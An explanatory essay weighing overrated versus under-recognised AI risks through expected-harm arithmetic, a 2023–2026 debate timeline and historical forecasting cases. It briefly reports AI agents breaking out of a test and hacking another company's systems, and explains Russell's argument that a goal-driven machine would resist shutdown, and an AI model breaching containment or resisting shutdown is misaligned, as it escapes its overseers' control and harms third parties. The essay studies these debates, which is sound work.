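# Overrated and Under-Recognised AI Risks, and Why Near Inventions Are Called Science Fiction

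## What it means to overrate, overlook or postpone a risk

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers deserve the most attention. AI's present harms include fraud, discrimination, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and loss of privacy. Existential risk, at the other extreme, is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Other dangers fall between these and depend on abilities that AI systems have only partly acquired, such as running a large cyberattack without human help. Since 2023, researchers, executives and journalists have repeatedly accused one another of worrying about the wrong dangers.

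Their accusations mix three claims: that a risk gets too much attention, that a risk gets too little, and that people place a capability too far in the future, dismissing something nearly ready as science fiction.

Many writers combine a claim about how much attention a risk gets with a claim about when it will arrive. In May 2023 Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in *No need to wait for the future* that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from the dangers AI poses now, and that the field is not on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence, if such machines are possible at all. The complaint about attention does not depend on the forecast. Someone who expects such machines within ten years might still think newspapers write about them too much. Even if the machines are fifty years away, a person who thinks preparation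 will take decades might want more research on them now.

### Attention share and expected harm

A risk's attention share is the fraction of all news items, papers, funding or policy work on AI risk that is devoted to it. A risk might get half of the news coverage but a twentieth of the research money, so anyone who complains about attention has to say which kind they mean. Sauvik Das, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI and cybersecurity, specified media attention in ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), where he called the "media hype" about existential risk "disproportionate to its likelihood".

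Expected harm is the probability of a harm in a stated period multiplied by its size, so an unlikely harm can still matter a lot if it is large enough. A risk is overrated if it gets more attention than its expected harm justifies, and under-recognised if it gets less. The simplest check is to compare each risk's share of attention with its share of total expected harm.

Consider a hypothetical case with only two risks over the next ten years. Risk A has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people, or 100 expected deaths. Risk B has a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. A therefore accounts for about 9% of the expected deaths. If A gets 60% of the attention, it is overrated, because its share of the attention is more than six times its share of the expected deaths. B gets the other 40% of the attention, although it accounts for about 91% of the expected deaths.

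If B's probability drops to 0.001% and nothing else changes, B's expected deaths fall to 10, A's share of the harm rises to 91%, and the verdict reverses.

| Chance of B in ten years | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B | A's share of expected harm | A's share of attention | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 100 | 1,000 | 9% | 60% | Overrated |
| 0.0067% (1 in 15,000) | 100 | 67 | 60% | 60% | In proportion |
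| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 100 | 10 | 91% | 60% | Under-recognised |

The answer depends on whether B's chance is above or below about 1 in 15,000, which is hard to judge from experience. A decade without the disaster is 99.9% likely if B's chance is 1 in 1,000 and 99.999% likely if it is 1 in 100,000, so observing one gives almost no reason to prefer either estimate.

Risk estimates within a single organisation have differed by more than this. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, cite the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100, a thousand times higher. Repeated shuttle flights can eventually test such estimates, but there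 is no comparable record for human extinction.

Price and Connelly state as a general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule becomes very demanding when extinction replaces risk B. With eight billion lives at stake, a split of 60% to A and 40% to extinction is proportionate if the chance of extinction is about 1 in 120 million. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than that would have to call it under-recognised in this two-risk world.

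Some people take a result like this as a strong reason to study extinction. Others distrust the multiplication, because a very small probability that nobody can measure, multiplied by a very large number, can produce almost any answer. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (p(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe) accepts that AI brings real risks but calls for a close look at the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims of this sort. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED feature, the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

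The example counts deaths because deaths are easy to count. Discrimination in hiring and loss of privacy kill few people directly. To compare them with a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, an analyst needs a common unit, and the choice of unit changes the shares.

Shares also always add up to 100%, so if A's share is too large, B's must be too small. This doesn't show that coverage of A took readers or money away from B, because the total can grow. Crowding out is the claim that attention to one risk does take attention from another. Testing this requires experiments or counts over time. Price and Connelly think it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once.

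### Readiness, dates and what attention can achieve

Readiness is how far a capability has come, and it has four steps:

1. Researchers have argued for the capability in theory.
2. Someone has shown it in a laboratory.
3. Skilled people use it in the field.
4. Its use is routine.

Two people can appear to contradict each other about what AI can do when they are thinking of different stages of development. For example, "AI cannot do this" may be true of routine use even if AI has already done it in a laboratory.

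Some events are hard to place on the scale. In 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal) broke out of a test and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. ABC7 San Francisco reported that the developers had deliberately removed safeguards for the test. That makes the event look like a laboratory result, but the agents entered a real company's systems. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Daryl Flack of the firm Avella Security warns against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that such systems are about to operate at scale and beyond human control. He is warning against moving a capability up the scale too quickly. People who postpone a risk make the opposite mistake of leaving a capability on a step it has already passed.

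Misjudging when a capability will arrive can lead people to give a risk too much or too little attention, because expected harm always refers to a stated period. Suppose risk B requires some new capability and would have a 0.1% chance of happening in the coming decade if that capability existed. A forecaster who is sure the capability will exist from the start uses 0.1%, as in the top row of the table. A forecaster who gives it only a 1 in 100 chance of arriving in time multiplies the two figures and gets 0.001%, as in the bottom row. The two may agree completely about how dangerous the capability is and how many people it would kill, and still disagree about which risk is overrated.

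Attention should also depend on how much it can reduce the harm. In the first version of the example, B has ten times A's expected harm. Suppose a million dollars spent on A would cut its probability by a tenth and prevent 10 expected deaths, while the same sum spent on B would cut its probability by only half of one per cent and prevent 5. The next million should then go to A. Comparing shares is a first approximation that works best when money and effort do about as much good on one risk as on another.

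### The dispute from 2023 to December 2026

The dispute took its current form in the spring of 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, spoke publicly about its dangers, which prompted the comment by Mittelstadt and Wachter. In May, more than 100 AI professors joined a public warning about extinction (Brauner and Chan, 2023, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*).

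On 21 June 2023 six AI researchers, among them Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter, replied in The Conversation with *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*. They called AI that is superior to humans at every task even more speculative than general AI, and asked for a focus on the problems of existing systems. The same month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In their reply of July 2023, Price and Connelly quote the editorial and note that it ended by setting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" against serious discussion of "actual risks". The word "actual" adds a judgement about likelihood to a complaint about attention. Price and Connelly objected mainly to that judgement, which they thought the editors lacked the expertise to make. In August Brauner and Chan argued that doomsday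 risks are real and that present harms deserve discussion too.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment science), then posted on X his personal estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. At that probability, extinction alone would mean at least 800 million expected deaths, and hardly any other risk would deserve a share of the attention. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports both statements and disagrees with them. He worries more about people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

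Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The dangers it lists include loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption, so they go well beyond extinction. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported his warning that, without stronger safeguards, AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm that takes over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

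Critics had already begun to answer. On 10 September Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that AI already causes harm and that constant talk about the end of the world has made matters worse. Four days later the science writer Philip Ball (2026) made the same argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. In 2023, by contrast, Price and Connelly had recommended that institutions listen to the experts who warn them, so part of the disagreement is about who counts as an expert. Researchers outside the companies also disagree. Peter Slattery of MIT told ABC7 San Francisco that he gives some credence to a loss of human control, though he thinks it is very uncertain whether AI can keep improving itself. Das said he had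 not yet seen a compelling account of how a catastrophe would happen.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the complaint on 2 November. In Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, he said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but objected that this worry leaves no room for a thousand other things, above all the effect of AI on jobs. His claim that one worry crowds out others does not depend on extinction being impossible or even distant.

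People who want less talk of doom disagree about what should replace it. Mollick wants a policy response on jobs, while Mittelstadt and Wachter named bias, misinformation and the environmental impact of computing. Khlaaf fears the use of unreliable AI models in nuclear operations. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers control of AI by a few companies the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). In the same programme, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that superintelligent AI would go "catastrophically wrong" if built with current methods. People in both camps worry about concentrated power, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who wants to slow the most advanced systems, as Mediafax reports.

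The newest episode concerns when encryption might be broken. Specialists have long expected quantum computers to break the encryption that protects banking and private messages, but the publicly known machines are still too small and fragile to do it, as The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* explains. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical attack on the newer methods meant to resist quantum computers, and outside cryptographers saw little practical danger in it. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

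Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, then urged organisations to adopt the newer methods at once. *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) describes the private briefings that preceded this call. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said people should assume that two widely used systems, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, are affected. A second government statement, which the NSA also signed, said the advances did not yet pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

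The two official statements are compatible if the NSA's first warning concerns the possible size of the damage and the second statement concerns readiness. Outsiders cannot check this, because nobody has published the discoveries behind the warning. The experts cited in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still advised businesses to move quickly to the new algorithms. These algorithms already exist, so effort spent now can reduce the harm even while its probability is unknown. On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

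## Why near inventions are called science fiction and distant ones are hyped

Readers of the December 2026 encryption warnings had to judge a capability that nobody had published. People in that position may dismiss something that is nearly ready or believe in something that is decades off. Novelists, sociologists and philosophers have tried to explain both mistakes, and several of their explanations predict patterns that a researcher could look for.

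### Dismissing what is close

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways experts wrongly declare an invention impossible. He set them out in essays that he began writing in 1958 and published as the book *Profiles of the Future* in 1962, according to the Clarke Foundation's *Arthur C Clarke*. A failure of nerve happens when forecasters have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's example is Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible when other writers had already set out the basic facts of aeronautics, according to Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), a reprint of the chapter on imagination. A failure of imagination happens when forecasters reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for discoveries still to come.

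A historian could tell the two failures apart by looking for answers to the sceptics' objections in the literature of the time. If the failure was one of nerve, the answers should be there, and careful reading could have prevented it. If it was one of imagination, the objections should look sound for their date, and careful reading could not have helped because the discovery that removed them came later.

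Clarke also turned his examples into a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong", in the wording given by Worlds Without End. His examples can't establish that, because he picked them for being wrong. A fair test would sample all such statements, including correct ones such as denials that anyone can build a perpetual-motion machine. It would also need dates, because "this is possible" can never turn out false if the speaker sets no deadline.

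Calling something science fiction is a quick way to dismiss it. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, stated, "Unlike in the movies, there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon", and added that such robots were probably not even possible. The computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that the report offered no argument or evidence for this. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he suspected that the real motive was a tribal wish to defend the field against what its members saw as attacks.

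We can't infer that a technology is unlikely from its appearance in films. Suppose someone gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, then learns that there is a film about it. The film should change the estimate only if technologies that will arrive in that time are more or less likely to get a film than those that won't. Film-makers choose technologies for drama, so the estimate should stay near 10%. Anyone who lowers it to 1% because of the film needs a reason to believe that technologies that won't arrive in that time are about eleven times as likely to get a film as those that will.

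Films do add improbable details. A plot in which robots come to hate people and march on a city needs several things to happen together, and each one makes the plot less likely. Rejecting that plot does not rule out simpler versions of the danger. In Russell's version, a machine with a fixed objective would resist being switched off, without any hatred or fear of death, because it could not achieve its objective once off.

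Fiction can also mislead people who believe in the danger. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction gives engineers ideas and lends some concepts credibility they have not earned. In Prospect, Philip Ball traces the rebellious machine from *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *RUR* (1920) to the *Terminator* films, and thinks this history has prepared audiences to accept what the industry tells them. If he is right, the fact that many people find the idea of a machine rebellion believable is weaker evidence for it, though the history doesn't show whether the idea is true.

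People often use "science fiction" to mean "too far off to matter". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared concern about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied by imagining that astronomers find an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because we couldn't know beforehand how long a solution would take.

### Overselling what is distant

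In 2006 Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente drew together what they called the sociology of expectations, which looks at the effects promises have before anyone knows whether they are true. When a laboratory promises a result, the promise attracts funders and partners. Competitors fear being left out and promise something similar. The promise then becomes a target that staff have to meet. This can happen without anyone lying, though a laboratory that makes modest promises may lose funding to one that promises more.

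If this account is right, organisations should make their boldest promises when they are raising money and have little that others can test, and the promised dates should slip. A researcher could check this by comparing a company's public claims with the dates of its funding rounds and product launches. Grba describes the AI industry as having a thriving culture of overstatement, which is consistent with this account. But a company that wants investment has just as much reason to publicise a true result, so we can't tell which claims are false from the motive alone.

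Critics can spread a sales pitch too. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes over the seller's claims and presents them as fears. In *You’re Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) welcomed the growing literature on technology's problems but objected to this part of it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke about a "mind-control ray", which refers to Meta's claim to investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta controls minds accept that claim and present it as a danger.

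If Vinsel is right, critics' claims about what a technology can do will trace back to company announcements rather than independent tests. Anyone can check this by following the footnotes. One claim worth checking this way, from Russell's article, is that social-media algorithms manipulate people's preferences, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". Vinsel would presumably ask who measured the effect. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that he also objected in 2024 that academics who denounce the harms of technology often go on to research hyped products that few people use yet.

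Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea of criti-hype to warnings of extinction. The 2023 *Nature* editorial similarly argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*).

If talk of extinction were a sales technique, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, reported the reverse. He said many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but he hears the same people express fear in private. He is a single witness, and he was defending his own warning. But Marcus, who rejects the warning, also concludes that many people at these companies believe what they say. He objects to the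 effect of a decade of doom talk, which he thinks has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, with investors putting in billions more each time. That could be true even if every speaker is sincere. Supporting it would require comparing investment after prominent warnings with investment in similar periods without them, since AI has attracted money for other reasons too.

Criti-hype is a fault in how a critic formed a belief, but the belief may still be true. If independent testers confirm what the company claimed, the danger is real, and a critic who repeated the claim without checking it was right by luck.

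### How "if" turns into "then"

In *If and Then*, a paper on the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, Nordmann (2007) traced much of the trouble to how people build their sentences. A writer begins with a technology that might conceivably exist ("if this were possible"), then moves to a consequence that demands attention now. By the end of the sentence, the reader is treating the technology as something on its way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

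His clearest example is ageing. One can fairly say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. The foreshortened version is that anyone who doubts that research can achieve this within some relevant period is complicit in murder. Only the foreshortened version gives people a reason to fund the research, because it makes funding it a duty.

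Foreshortening means treating the assumption behind a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, as already true. This leaves out a step, which is to multiply the forecast by the chance that the capability arrives. The result is a hundred times too high if that chance is 1%, but only about 1.1 times too high if it is 90%. Nordmann's complaint is therefore strongest for capabilities that exist only in theory.

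Extrapolation is one way to drop the "if" from a claim about the future. Nordmann cites draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. According to the minutes, their speed rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, about five letters, a minute some four years later, and at a similar rate of progress they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020.

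Two data points can't support a date like that. Speech at 150 five-letter words a minute is about 6,000 bits a minute on the same scale. The speed would reach that around 2013 if it kept multiplying by twenty every four years, but it would take another six centuries if it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years.

In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported an implant that turned a patient's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute, against roughly 160 in ordinary conversation. So the workshop's date was too early, but Nordmann had doubted that any trend led towards speech-like communication at all. He had better grounds for distinguishing such devices from machines that read thoughts, since the implant decodes signals that would normally move the mouth and face.

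Nordmann had two objections besides the misleading grammar. He wrote that ethical concern is scarce and that people should not squander it on incredible futures, which is an early version of the crowding-out claim. He also thought people cannot coherently imagine themselves as beings without human limits. This second objection applies far more to human enhancement than to AI, because people can fear what a machine might do without imagining being one.

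Nordmann included AI among his incredible futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not evidence for it. He was right about the logic, but he also proposed recognising reasonable extrapolations by looking for visions that underlie research somebody is already funding. By 2019, as Russell pointed out, the world was devoting huge resources to building ever more capable AI, so human-level AI now passes that test, whatever one thinks of its chances.

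The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, arguing that the focus on speculation is a distraction and that what matters is putting effort where it protects or creates the most value. If ethicists refused to discuss anything too speculative, she argued, they would exclude some of the most important ethical projects and leave scientists without ethical guidance while they were still deciding what to build. A very bad outcome can deserve preparation even if it is highly unlikely, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, Johnson and Romanis (2023) similarly warn that judging all of bioethics by the same standards of practical impact could wrongly restrict its speculative branch.

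Roache's reply refutes the case for banning discussion of remote scenarios. It is weaker against the charge that foreshortening makes them look more probable than the evidence allows. She said this was not by itself a compelling reason to stop speculating, and she may be right. But her own standard requires people to weigh outcomes by their likelihood, and they can't do that with inflated probabilities. The two positions are compatible if writers discuss remote scenarios but make clear that they are conditional, preferably by estimating the probability that the condition will be met.

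Someone could also test Nordmann's claim by following one forecast from a research paper to a press release to a politician's speech and counting words such as "if", "might" and "could". If he is right, those words should become rarer along the way.

### What papers on existential risk take for granted

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) draw on Nordmann in a review of academic papers about existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large scholarly databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 entries, or 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers, with at least two of the three reviewers reading each one.

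Many of the 81 papers compare machines with humans as if they were competing, and use success in games or benchmarks as evidence of general ability. A considerable share tie loss of control to consciousness or sentience, often without showing how a machine would acquire either. The reviewers found that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) was badly defined throughout. They were also struck that almost none of the papers discuss what advanced AI would need from the outside world, such as chips, investment, server farms and political support. David Thorstad, one of the exceptions, argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim, given hardware limits and falling research productivity.

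Bareis and colleagues also distrust precise dates and percentages, which they think give forecasts an air of objectivity and turn forecasters into "experts". One example is the philosopher Leonard Dung's conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers' warning about false precision is fair, but a forecaster who writes only that something is "plausible" can never be shown to have been wrong.

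The review's checklist covers how a paper defines AI, whether it treats some human-like property as bound to emerge, which economic and political conditions it assumes, and who gains from the attention. These questions are useful for any forecast, including a reassuring one. Some assumptions matter more than others. Without the assumption that AI will be conscious, some of the 81 papers would fail, but Russell's argument about switching a machine off would still hold because it doesn't depend on consciousness. A shortage of chips or electricity, however, would delay every version of the danger.

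The reviewers' evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. They accept that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and weak arguments for a claim do not make it false. They describe how common each assumption is with words such as "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell whether it appears in thirty papers or seventy. They also acknowledge that two databases miss part of the field, including critics who seem to publish elsewhere.

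### Whether insiders know best

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the people who built and used guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and in 1990 described a pattern he called the certainty trough. The people who produce the technical knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they know how the tests were done and where the results might mislead. Loyal users and managers, who see only the results, are the most confident. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle.

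The Challenger disaster fits this pattern, since NASA's managers were far more confident in the shuttle than its engineers were. Price recounts that on the day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues at Thiokol, which supplied the seals that failed, argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

If the certainty trough applies to AI, researchers who train and test the systems should give wider ranges of estimates than sales staff, investors and ministers do. A survey that recorded each person's job could check this. It would need separate questions about capability and control, because someone can be confident about one and doubtful about the other. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger wrote that he expects superintelligence to be possible, but that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning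 it. MacKenzie would expect that doubt about alignment from someone close to the work.

Ball thinks the public has become too willing to listen to such people. In Prospect he complains that journalists hardly asked why Coxon and Hubinger should be believed, and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. His example is a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only say "Wow." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks interviewers believe people from the industry too readily and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

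Hubinger's post drew 37.2 million views, so insiders had an audience. A few striking interviews aren't enough to show whether interviewers challenged insiders less than they challenged critics. Researchers would need to record who speaks in a large sample of news items, in what role, and whether anyone questions them. Marcus, Ball and other critics published their replies within days, so the press did not shut them out. Bender may still be right on a narrower point, that editors present industry staff as witnesses and everyone else as commentators.

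The obvious defence of insiders is that they work with systems nobody outside has seen. That access can matter a great deal, as it did with the encryption warnings. An engineer who has spent months with an unreleased model has evidence about its abilities that linguists and philosophers can't get.

That evidence is strong on what a system can do today and helps somewhat in predicting what the next one will do. It is little help in judging whether governments would react in time, or how a machine would go about killing eight billion people. Marcus draws a similar line. He defends Coxon against claims that he was an entry-level employee, since Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and accepts him as a witness to what people in these companies think. But he sees much less reason to credit such people with broad knowledge of how the world works or how wars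 are fought. Ball gives the parallel example of Hinton, who suspects that today's AI is conscious, though very few cognitive scientists agree.

People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI, so agreement among the staff partly reflects who joined. To separate this effect from that of inside access, a researcher could ask insiders and outsiders to forecast test results a few months ahead, then compare their forecasts with the results. If access matters most, insiders should be clearly more accurate about unreleased models, and their lead should shrink on questions about politics or the distant future.

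### How small a chance deserves attention

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks people can decide what to do before they know who is right. He and Connelly had set out the rule that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, which Price sums up as "Big bang, low bar". He points out that institutions already work this way. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts try harder to avoid false alarms, so they let some guilty people go rather than risk convicting innocent ones.

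Nordmann accused Bostrom and a co-author of reversing the burden of proof by asking those who would not prepare for an unknown future to justify themselves. Price's answer is that the burden belongs with whoever wants to set an extinction risk aside. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

Few arguments are reliable enough to meet that standard. Suppose a critic is 99% sure of an argument that AI can't cause extinction, and the chance of extinction is 1% if the argument is wrong. Then the overall chance is at least 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. That is a thousand times Price's limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

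Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could demand attention by describing a large enough catastrophe. By this arithmetic, a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew of seven is equivalent to a 1 in 114 billion chance of losing eight billion people, since both amount to about 0.07 expected deaths. Nobody can tell a danger that improbable from an invented one. It is just as easy to construct the opposite fear, since precautions might also have a minute chance of causing a disaster. Marcus makes a serious version of this argument, that if warnings of doom have strengthened the companies building AI, attention carries a danger of its own.

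Part of the objection no longer applies if we distinguish paying attention to a risk from acting on it. Paying a few researchers to examine a scenario costs little, so a small chance of disaster can justify it, while halting an industry costs so much that the chance would have to be much larger. Price's rule that people should always keep an eye on how things could go badly wrong is an argument for examining such scenarios.

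Price concedes that the objection is reasonable, but replies that we can rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, which screens out anyone who invents arbitrary threats. He also replies that the problem doesn't arise for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Both replies depend on those experts being good judges of the risk, which Ball, Bender and Marcus dispute. Even if we divide estimates like Hubinger's by a thousand, the risk is still about 1 in 10,000, well above Price's threshold. But if the estimates carry no information, his second reply fails, and the case for attention has to rest on the chance that the sceptics' arguments are wrong.

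## Past inventions that were dismissed or oversold

Price's low bar for extinction risks depends heavily on the chance that a confident sceptic is wrong, so it matters how often confident sceptics have been wrong before. Writers on both sides answer with stories. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning against superintelligent AI, retells how a leading physicist dismissed the nuclear chain reaction. People who think AI is oversold cite Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. To judge these stories, we need to know what the people in them knew at the time and what reasons they gave.

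### Powered flight, 1903

On 7 October 1903 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a piloted flying machine over the Potomac, and it fell straight into the river. Two days later the New York Times suggested that a machine that really flew might take between one million and ten million years. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes the paper's reasoning that if a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become fit for flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might need a thousand times as long. The passage doesn't explain the factor of a thousand. On 10 December, after a second crash, the paper advised Langley to find more useful work, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). The Wright brothers flew a week later, 69 days after the first editorial.

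The astronomer Simon Newcomb had better arguments, which he published in the Independent on 22 October. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the time, explains one about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a small flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area rises only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the bigger machine must fly about 41% faster to stay up. This is correct if the design stays the same, but an inventor can also change the design or fit a better engine.

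Newcomb's other objection, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), was about landing. He pointed out that speed alone holds an aeroplane up, so a pilot who stops "falls a dead mass". But a pilot does not have to stop in the air. A gliding machine keeps its speed by losing height, and the pilot raises its nose just above the ground. Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany in the 1890s, and Wilbur Wright had described the brothers' own glides to engineers in Chicago in 1901. Because the answer was in print, this objection was a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense.

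Newcomb was less wrong than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History quotes the same article as saying that the twentieth century would quite likely see people fly between continents much faster than a bird. He thought this would take new scientific discoveries, as he had also said in *Is the Airship Coming?*. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He was wrong to think that what was needed had yet to be discovered. Wilbur Wright, who was already working on flight, later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

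### Nuclear energy, 1933

Newspapers had been overselling atomic energy for thirty years when Ernest Rutherford called it "moonshine" in September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes press claims from around 1903 that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the earth. Rutherford disliked such talk, and in 1914 he had told the US National Academy of Sciences that the atomic bombs in a recent H. G. Wells novel did not look promising "at present".

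In 1933, he compared the energy released by splitting atoms with the energy needed to split them. At his Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for single particles). If accelerating each proton takes half a million electronvolts, at least one in 34 must split an atom for the experiment to release as much energy as it uses. Far fewer than one in a million did, because protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other.

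So the remark was correct about the method he was discussing. In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford limited it to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". A cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) soon left out that limit, reporting under the heading "A theory exploded" that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. Nordmann's complaint that writers drop the "if" from exciting predictions also applies to this dismissal.

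Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, read about the speech in The Times on 12 September. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he worked out a way round the problem that afternoon, though historians dispute the date. Neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, carry no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, those two could release four, and so on. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in half a kilogram of uranium, without anyone having to accelerate each particle.

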